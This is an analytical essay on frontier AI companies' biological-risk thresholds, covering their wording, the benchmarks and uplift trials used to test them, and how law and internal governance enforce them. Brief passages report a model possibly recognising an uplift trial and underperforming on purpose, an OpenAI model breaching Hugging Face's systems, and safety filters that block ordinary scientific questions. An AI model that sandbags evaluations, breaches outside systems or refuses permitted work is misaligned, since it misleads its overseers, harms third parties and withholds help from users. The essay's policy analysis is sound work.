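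The harm a model could do also depends on how the company releases it. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, whereas a company can vet the users of a model it runs itself. Anterola and colleagues therefore adjust expected harm for the type of release. Google DeepMind defines its levels "absent mitigation measures", which suggests that a company could not avoid reaching a level by vetting users. That rule is sensible because the company is supposed to use the threshold to decide whether it needs such measures.

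### Where agreement stops

The companies broadly agree that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can significantly help people with little expertise to produce or use known biological threats. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI used slight variations on this threshold. Specialists from universities and governments took part in the discussions behind its brief. A year later, Anterola and colleagues found that the lower levels in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind meant much the same thing.

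Companies have good reasons to begin with novices. Many more people have a basic scientific education than have years of experience with dangerous pathogens, so a tool that removed the need for experience would increase the number of possible attackers. Evaluators can also recruit students for trials, while few world-leading specialists have time to take part.

But this agreement covers only wording, and two companies could adopt an identical sentence while using different tests, baselines and ideas of "significant". The Frontier Model Forum added that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, since people also need laboratories and materials. It recommended using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, much as a research funder uses a list to trigger review.

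Developers agree less about experts. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled people. According to METR's record, Microsoft and Meta also cover help to experts with known threats, which Microsoft rates as Medium. Anthropic and OpenAI have no level for that combination, perhaps because an expert needs less help with a known agent. Google DeepMind has only one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That level covers people with low to medium resources, so Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's level for novel weapons or OpenAI's Critical level.

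Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper levels describe different abilities. A model that could operate laboratory equipment and carry out every step of making a regulated agent without human help would reach OpenAI's Critical level, but not Anthropic's level for novel weapons, because the agent is already known. A model that replaced a rare specialist on a team of human scientists could reach Anthropic's level without running any equipment. It might also reach OpenAI's if its help enabled an expert on the team to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. A shared minimum threshold would be easier to set for novices and known threats than for experts and novel threats.

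### The framework from Shanghai

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the 12 frameworks on METR's list is Chinese. The best-known Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework is for developers of general-purpose AI and covers biological threats, among other dangers.

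The framework has two lines for each danger. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that developers should not accept. The lines divide models into three zones, each with its own consequence:

- Green: the developer may release the model in the ordinary way and continue to monitor it.
- Yellow: the developer needs stronger safeguards and must control the release.
- Red: the developer should suspend development, release or both.

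Assessors assign a model to a zone by considering where the developer will deploy it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. This method combines a capability threshold with some of the information needed for an outcome-based threshold. When the laboratory's researchers first tested recent models, they could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

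The zones impose requirements similar to those of OpenAI's levels. A model at OpenAI's High level needs safeguards before release, as does a model in the yellow zone. At the Critical level, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI's rules call for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This is close to the response in the red zone. An international standard could therefore match the American and Chinese frameworks by the actions they require of developers. Matching them by model abilities would be harder, because two developers might both promise to suspend work at the highest level but disagree about which abilities belong there.

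### Why the thresholds contain no lists

None of these thresholds contains a list of agents or activities. OpenAI comes closest because it relies on official lists. Its Critical level refers to a "regulated" biological threat and gives "a novel CDC Class A biological agent" as an example of how dangerous a new threat might be. The CDC, the US public health agency, sorts agents that terrorists might use into categories by priority.

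There is a strong case for leaving lists out of the thresholds. A model that can explain why an experiment failed can do so for many organisms, so its ability is not specific to any one agent. A list would also miss novel threats, which the upper levels address. A developer that published a detailed list of the agents or experiments its model helped with most would create an information hazard.

OpenAI's phrase "known biological threats" covers agents that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. It includes both a toxin that could kill a few people and a virus that could start a pandemic, and an outsider can't tell from the wording whether help with the toxin alone would be enough for a model to reach OpenAI's High threshold. Magic, which makes coding models, avoided part of this ambiguity because its threshold refers to a non-expert who could make a viable pandemic agent. That threshold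 is clearer, but it doesn't cover help with a toxin or with a bacterium that rarely spreads between people.

Referring to official lists also causes problems, because the lists differ. For example, three *Brucella* species are on the Australia Group's list but no longer on the American one, so whether they count as "regulated" under OpenAI's Critical level depends on which list an evaluator consults. A developer in Shanghai would have little reason to follow an American list.

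The Frontier Model Forum names five broad tasks that evaluators should examine, ranging from expert-level scientific reasoning to independent biological research. This set of tasks falls between a list and a general description. Like an activity list, it identifies what to examine without naming organisms, and it is general enough to reveal little sensitive information. It does not specify how well a model must perform on each task.

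Developers have to choose which agents to cover when they write test questions about known threats, and that selection works as an agent list even if they don't publish it. Two companies with the same threshold may therefore be testing for different dangers. Outsiders could check this if companies published the broad classes of agent their tests cover, while keeping the questions private.

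## How developers decide whether a biological threshold is crossed

To apply the conditional commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic has to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, and no test measures "significant help" directly. Specialists at the company write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides.

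Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls on developers to make a strong argument that people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The company no longer specifies in advance which test results would determine whether a threshold is crossed. Most of the evidence for such arguments comes from benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift trials.

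Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how a developer can gather the cheapest evidence first and the most expensive last. The developer first compares the new model with an earlier one that it has judged safe enough. If the new model is stronger, the developer tests whether the model removes an obstacle that experts think now stops attackers. If no obstacle seems to remain, the developer asks some people to work through a large part of a simulated scenario with the model and others without it. In practice, developers often take these steps in parallel.

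### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to any model. If a model scores poorly even after evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, that is good evidence that it can't help much. A high score is harder to interpret. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

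Many older benchmarks are also saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate stronger models from weaker ones. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged this about a set of long written questions on biological threats.

Models can still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Expert virologists average about 22 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 30 per cent in 2024, GPT-5 about 41 per cent in 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 52 per cent in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reached 56 per cent in June 2026. GPT-4o beat the experts but remained below OpenAI's High level, so a model can outscore experts on this test without crossing a threshold.

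Scores also depend on what the marking scheme rewards. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks notable. On one of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.82, while the generally more capable Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks, and did not think the model had become less able. This explanation is plausible, but it means Anthropic can't conclude much from the 0.80 line alone.

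### Red teams and small uplift trials

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, usually a version without its normal refusals, and rate its answers. They may discover abilities that nobody had thought to write a question about. But they already know the subject, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed, and their ratings are opinions. For example, the red-teamers who developed scenarios with Mythos 5 also judged whether the results were feasible.

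In an uplift trial, the organisers give some participants a model and the internet, give a control group only the internet, and compare the results. Suitable participants are scarce, so the groups are often very small. In one of Anthropic's 2026 trials, on chemical weapons, seven chemists had the model and three did not.

Anterola and colleagues report the results of earlier Anthropic trials in which graders scored written laboratory procedures. The uplift was 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The second result was just short of the ratio of two that Anthropic had chosen beforehand as a signal. These ratios compare the graders' scores, so they do not mean that an attack would be nearly twice as likely to succeed.

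Anthropic reported these figures without confidence intervals, which would have shown how much they might vary by chance. In a small trial, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Suppose that in an invented trial five people without a model average 40 marks and five people with one average 78.8, a ratio of 1.97. If one person in the second group had earned ten more marks, the ratio would have been 2.02 and the result would have passed the signal.

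The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. This may have been chance. Anterola and colleagues also suggest that the model may have recognised the trial as a test and performed below its real ability. That would be more serious than a noisy result, because it could affect red-teaming and benchmarks too.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

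A novice may not be able to carry out a written procedure, even one that gets high marks. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether novices could carry out procedures with help from AI models. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

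The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were a safe model of the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain that difference. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. More people in the model group also made partial progress, with the group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps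 that the organisers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit, but its results are consistent with a slight hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling of a novice's chance of success.

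The study was less sensitive than planned because the tasks proved so difficult. The organisers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to complete the central tasks. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Part of the difficulty was getting useful answers from the models. On one central task the models often gave wrong details, and participants who used them more did no better at growing cells. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

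The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. But people with more practice using AI, or with newer models, might have done better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

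No comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026 appears to have been published. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study done entirely on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer tasks, typically one each. This design can show whether a model supplies missing knowledge, but not whether a person can use that knowledge in a laboratory.

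### Multiplying the stages of an attack

Even a precise trial would cover only part of what an attacker has to do. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages, all of which must succeed. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each number is the chance that someone who has completed the earlier stages will complete the next one. The formula works for any number of stages. The example below has four unnamed stages with invented chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

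| Effect of the AI model | Chances at the four stages | Chance of overall success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0005 | – |
| Makes the first stage certain | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | Doubles |
| Raises the third stage to 0.4 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.002 | Quadruples |
| Does both | 1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.004 | Eight times |

A model that helps only with the first stage can at most double the overall chance, because no probability can exceed 1. A model that helps only with the third stage raises it more, even though the attacker would still fail at that stage more than half the time. A company that tested only the first stage could therefore see perfect scores from the less dangerous model and overlook the more dangerous one.

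The simple product can also make an attack look less likely than it is. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 0.1 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19. An analyst who entered 0.1 for that stage would underestimate the overall chance by almost half.

For cyberattacks, researchers can base such numbers partly on records of real incidents and on exercises in simulated networks. Anterola and colleagues find too little evidence to do the same in biology. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate the chances, but nobody can check their estimates against events. No published set of estimates covers every stage, states a clear baseline and has the backing of several companies.

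Anterola and colleagues found no existing test that covered the whole chain of stages in an attack, still separated strong models from stronger ones and was accepted beyond a single company. Many available tests concentrate on stages where models already do well, but evidence is missing for the stages most likely to stop an attacker. Those stages may also become easier as AI and laboratory automation improve, so a low estimate of the risk would need regular revision. For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues do not propose a numerical minimum threshold for biology.

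### Acting without proof

Developers still have to decide whether to release models based on this weak evidence. For the lower thresholds, they have used precautionary activation, which means applying a threshold's safeguards because they cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. Applying safeguards to a harmless model denies some biologists useful answers, but the harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected may be irreversible.

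In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower biological threshold because staff could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High in biology. In August it did the same for GPT-5, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

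The laboratory trial took place during the same summer. Participants could use Opus 4 series models throughout, and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. Precautionary activation does not require showing that a model gives significant help, and the trial's range of possible effects was too wide to rule out such help. The low completion rate therefore does not show that the two companies had been too cautious.

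In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's only threshold for biological and related weapons. That threshold depends on expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on capability, so the judgment does not show that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than GPT-5.

Once a company has activated a threshold's safeguards, it has little reason to remove them. By June 2026 Anthropic was assuming that a model as strong as Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold unless compelling evidence showed otherwise. Such evidence is unlikely to emerge for stronger models, so the question of whether Anthropic's leading models have crossed the lower threshold is now largely settled.

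The safeguards can affect harmless questions. Anthropic released the public version of Mythos 5 under the name Claude Fable 5, with filters that detect restricted biological topics. In Anthropic's own apps, a question that sets off a filter goes to an older model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of affected questions as sometimes comically broad. Anthropic admitted that it had put coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner, and said it would make the filters more precise. Until it does, a scientist at the public-health laboratory may get a weaker answer to an ordinary question about vaccines.

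### The decisions of 2026

By 2026 the difficult decisions were about the upper thresholds. Anthropic had already found it "less clear" that it could rule out Opus 4.5 having crossed its upper threshold. The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI decided about their main models between February and early September 2026.

| Month | Model | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated as crossed | Not declared crossed, but hard to rule out |
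| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Treated as High | Tests presented as ruling out Critical |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but near the border |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |

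OpenAI described the biological uplift from GPT-5.5 as modest. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that reviewers had found no plan that both drew heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed.

Anthropic assessed several other models mainly by comparing them with a stronger one. It concluded that Opus 4.8, released in May, was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was unsure how limited.

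Comparing new models with the strongest one saves a great deal of testing, but any mistake about the strongest model carries over to the others, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one field. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, summarises the reasoning for Opus 4.7 as Anthropic having been comfortable with Mythos and Opus 4.7 being weaker, but also notes that Opus 4.7 was relatively strong in chemistry.

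### Claude Opus 4.7 and the literal reading

Anthropic admitted that many models already met its upper threshold if "significantly help" was read literally. It instead judged Opus 4.7 by the danger the threshold was meant to identify, and concluded that the model had not crossed it.

Interpreting a rule by its purpose can be reasonable, but outsiders had only the published sentence. They could not have predicted that Anthropic would set aside the sentence's literal meaning, and they had no replacement wording to check the decision against.

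Anthropic also treated doubt about its two thresholds differently. Both used the phrase "significantly help". The company admitted that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower one, so it erred on the side of caution and applied the safeguards. When it was unclear whether the model had crossed the upper threshold, the company decided that it had not. This difference is defensible if the upper threshold is meant to signal a much rarer and greater danger, but it means that a finding of "not crossed" rests on a different standard of proof for each threshold.

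### Claude Mythos 5

Under Anthropic's revised wording, which took effect on 26 May 2026, a model crosses the upper threshold only if it can replace a rare specialist. Two weeks later, the company applied this wording to Mythos 5. It reported that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The model could probably also speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

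The April wording, read literally, would have required the opposite conclusion. Anthropic called the revision a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, part of an independent database of companies' terms. But for anyone relying on the published text, the revision changed which findings counted as a crossing, and it came shortly before a model for which the change mattered.

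Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. The teams finished in 16 hours, and independent graders estimated that such work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

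This suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but the exercise was small. If all six teams had been equally good and luck alone had decided their order, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. No team did the work without AI, so nobody can tell how far ahead the specialists would have been without the model, and the estimate of 40 to 95 days is a judgement.

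Other evidence supported the same conclusion. On a test of predicting the properties of unfamiliar biological sequences, Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of the 57 skilled people who had also taken it. Anthropic regards success on this test as necessary but not sufficient for the most worrying kind of design work. Some red-teamers also said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

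On the other side, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 was good at combining and extending published knowledge but seldom produced ideas that reviewers thought were really new. It also showed poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans despite flaws it had detected, and it underestimated how long work would take. In a trial with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, reviewers who examined the plans closely found at least one critical gap in each.

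Anthropic added that good test results often overstate how useful a model will be in ordinary work, and that getting the best results from a model still requires expertise in both science and AI. Nobody had tested the model's designs in a laboratory, so the company was unsure whether the model was more or less capable than its results suggested.

These reasons support the conclusion that Mythos 5 could not replace a leading specialist throughout a project. They are weaker evidence that it posed little danger, since a team that already has specialists may benefit from a faster and better-informed assistant. Anthropic partly accepted this. It judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model, and thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

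Anthropic therefore added safeguards without declaring the threshold crossed. New filters on Fable 5 restricted advanced biological research, and only vetted users with beneficial projects could use the full abilities of Mythos 5. These measures were close to what Anthropic plans under its current policy for a model that does cross the upper threshold, which is to extend its existing protections to more uses. The policy also recommends that, across the industry, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to steal such a model. Anthropic admitted that a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of stealing Mythos 5.

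In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model probably did not cross the upper threshold but objects to how Anthropic reached its decision. The decision depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had added no new automated test for the upper threshold since late May.

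The reviewers also suspected that the exercise on biological sequences had underestimated Mythos 5.1. They calculated that the human participants had received two to ten times as many resources as the model, which was limited to two hours and about $50 worth of text processing. Anthropic's own results partly support this objection. Mythos 5 did better on most measures when it had more time and could study earlier attempts, although the earlier attempts may have helped more than the time.

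Their most serious objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, even though it had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to examine for some other dangers. Outside assessors would face the same shortage of good tests, but they could read the unpublished evidence and say whether they would have made the same judgement. This matters most when the company itself says a model is close to the threshold.

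## What holds a developer to its own threshold

The American officials who enforce the select agent rules can inspect a laboratory and suspend its registration, but no such inspectorate exists for AI developers' thresholds. A developer writes the threshold, tests its own model, interprets any doubtful wording and can change the text. Enforcing such a rule means making the company face consequences for ignoring it or loosening it for convenience. The pressure can come from internal procedures, public exposure, the law or competitors' behavior, though competitors can also give a company reasons to relax the rule.

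### Who decides inside the company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They then share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The company needs the board and the trust to approve the assessment only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

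The same officer settles questions about what the policy means and, together with the chief executive, proposes amendments. The board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Under these rules, Anthropic set aside the literal meaning of its upper biological threshold in April 2026 and rewrote the threshold in May.

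Anthropic's employees may be a stronger check. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months with some passages removed, but at least 200 employees receive the full text. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they can send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

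At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks by the French non-profit SaferAI. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, and a committee of the board can then reverse their decision. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee.

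Such arrangements are unusual. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for having a board committee that oversees risk, and seven scored zero for internal audits of how they manage AI risk. Only Anthropic gave details of a senior executive responsible for its framework. In banking and aviation, companies separate the people who assess a risk from those who profit from taking it. Without that separation, the executive who wants to release a model on schedule may also decide whether the evidence about it is good enough.

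### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks make a company's duties depend partly on what other companies do. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat scenario possible. Google DeepMind compares its models with models already widely available. Its September 2025 framework also allows the company to justify a release by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. The previous version had no such provision.

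A more guarded clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

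The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a student or an attacker can already get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, a company that blocks the answer inconveniences the student without stopping the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But Stelling and colleagues observe that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for every company that measures itself against competitors.

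If one company releases a model with no biological filters, a second might respond by removing half of its own, and a third might then compare itself with both and remove some too. Each could truthfully say it had added only a little risk, but together they would have removed much of the protection. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective slows this process but does not prevent it, because the standard it promises to exceed can keep falling. The duty to announce an adjustment is more useful because it gives governments and other companies a chance to object.

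### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. The company confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer keep the promise, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

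According to the policy, the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a company that stops alone may not reduce it. Developers with the weakest safeguards would then "set the pace", and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

An invented example shows when the argument holds. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a company's model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. The company withdraws the model, and some of the 100 switch to a competitor's model that gives each of them a 2 in 1,000 chance, while the rest give up. If 80 switch, the expected number rises to 0.16. If only 30 switch, it falls to 0.06. The withdrawal reduces the risk whenever

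s × r < 1

where s is the share of people who switch and r is how many times more dangerous the competitor's model is. In this example r is 2, so the withdrawal helps if fewer than half of them switch. The formula leaves out slower effects, such as lost safety research on one side and extra time for governments to act on the other.

Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when competitors already offer a similar model with weaker safeguards, and weakest when Anthropic has the most capable model, because people who want to misuse it have no equivalent to turn to. The policy partly reflects this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It promises something similar for the case where all its leading competitors have strong safeguards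 and it has fallen behind them.

But both promises apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Biology is not part of the definition. If a model could replace a rare weapons specialist but not automate AI research, neither promise would require a delay, even if no competitor had anything similar. For such a model, Anthropic plans to widen its protections and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the promises do not cover, but this leaves the decision to the company.

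In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to the company. He also wrote that it had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, though he credited the original policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and legislators to require them. His main objection is persuasive. A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and for a leading AI company the main reason is that competitors continue. A promise that lapses for that reason offers little protection when it is most needed.

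However, the change was smaller than some headlines suggested, because the old pledge already had an exception. Stelling and colleagues quote the May 2025 version, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones and its own contribution to the risk would be small. The 2026 rewrite made this exception the general approach. A narrower revision could have kept the pledge for any dangerous abilities, including biological ones, that competitors' models did not yet have. Anthropic's reasons do not explain why it limited its promise to automated AI research.

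Companies can still pause without being sure that others will. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had found that a forthcoming model might have reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, and another OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes any lone pause impossible, but they were short and followed an embarrassing incident, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up a commercial lead for many months.

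### Can outsiders tell whether a company kept its word?

Stelling and colleagues examined what the frameworks commit companies to do. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions. One researcher scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on the criteria in the first three groups, and another did the same for the governance criteria. Two more checked the scores for consistency.

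The median score among the 12 companies was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, more than any of the 12, because no company had the best provision on every criterion. This suggests that companies could write much stronger frameworks using provisions that already exist, though a provision that suits one company may not suit another.

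The scores depend on the team's choice of criteria and weights, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company does 18 per cent of what safety requires. The team deliberately set a standard that older industries took decades to reach. It checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessment covered Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

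Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause. It is almost impossible for a company to break a promise that it may consider a pause if the risk seems unacceptable, because any decision is consistent with it. Outsiders could see a company break a more specific promise, such as to withhold a model if novices with its help do twice as well as a control group.

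For example, xAI committed to sharing the results of its evaluations, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Outsiders noticed because the promise was specific. Between the February and August 2025 versions of its framework, xAI also changed "would" to "may" in many statements about its actions and dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function".

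Stelling and colleagues noticed these changes by comparing successive versions. They found no clear justification for the changes, so they could not tell whether the companies had learned something or had weakened their standards. Anthropic did publish a long explanation of its February rewrite. Critics could respond to its stated reasons, but their responses did not lead the company to restore the pledge. Public exposure can embarrass a company and perhaps drive away staff or customers. It works poorly when a policy's wording is vague, and outsiders without access to the company still cannot tell whether its practices match its documents.

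### What the laws require

California was the first American state to give developers' frameworks legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All covered companies must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

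California's law requires a company to follow the framework it has published but does not prescribe what standards the framework must contain (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise its biological threshold and still comply by publishing the new wording and its reasons. The law would not require officials to decide whether the old threshold had been safer.

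*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a deliberate response to uncertainty. Because AI changes quickly, detailed rules might soon be useless, but waiting for complete evidence could leave people unprotected. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check, so officials will depend on news reports, tips from employees and their own suspicions. Singer and colleagues partly concede this by recommending that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

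Tips from employees are therefore important. The California Legislature required large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations, and allowed employees who win a retaliation suit to recover their legal fees. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for other breaches, up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

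A law of this kind can discourage precise promises, because a company that commits to a numerical threshold, which the attorney general can enforce, takes more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" measures. Companies can also separate their legal duties from their more ambitious policies. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. A company that breaches its Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not have breached the framework that California enforces.

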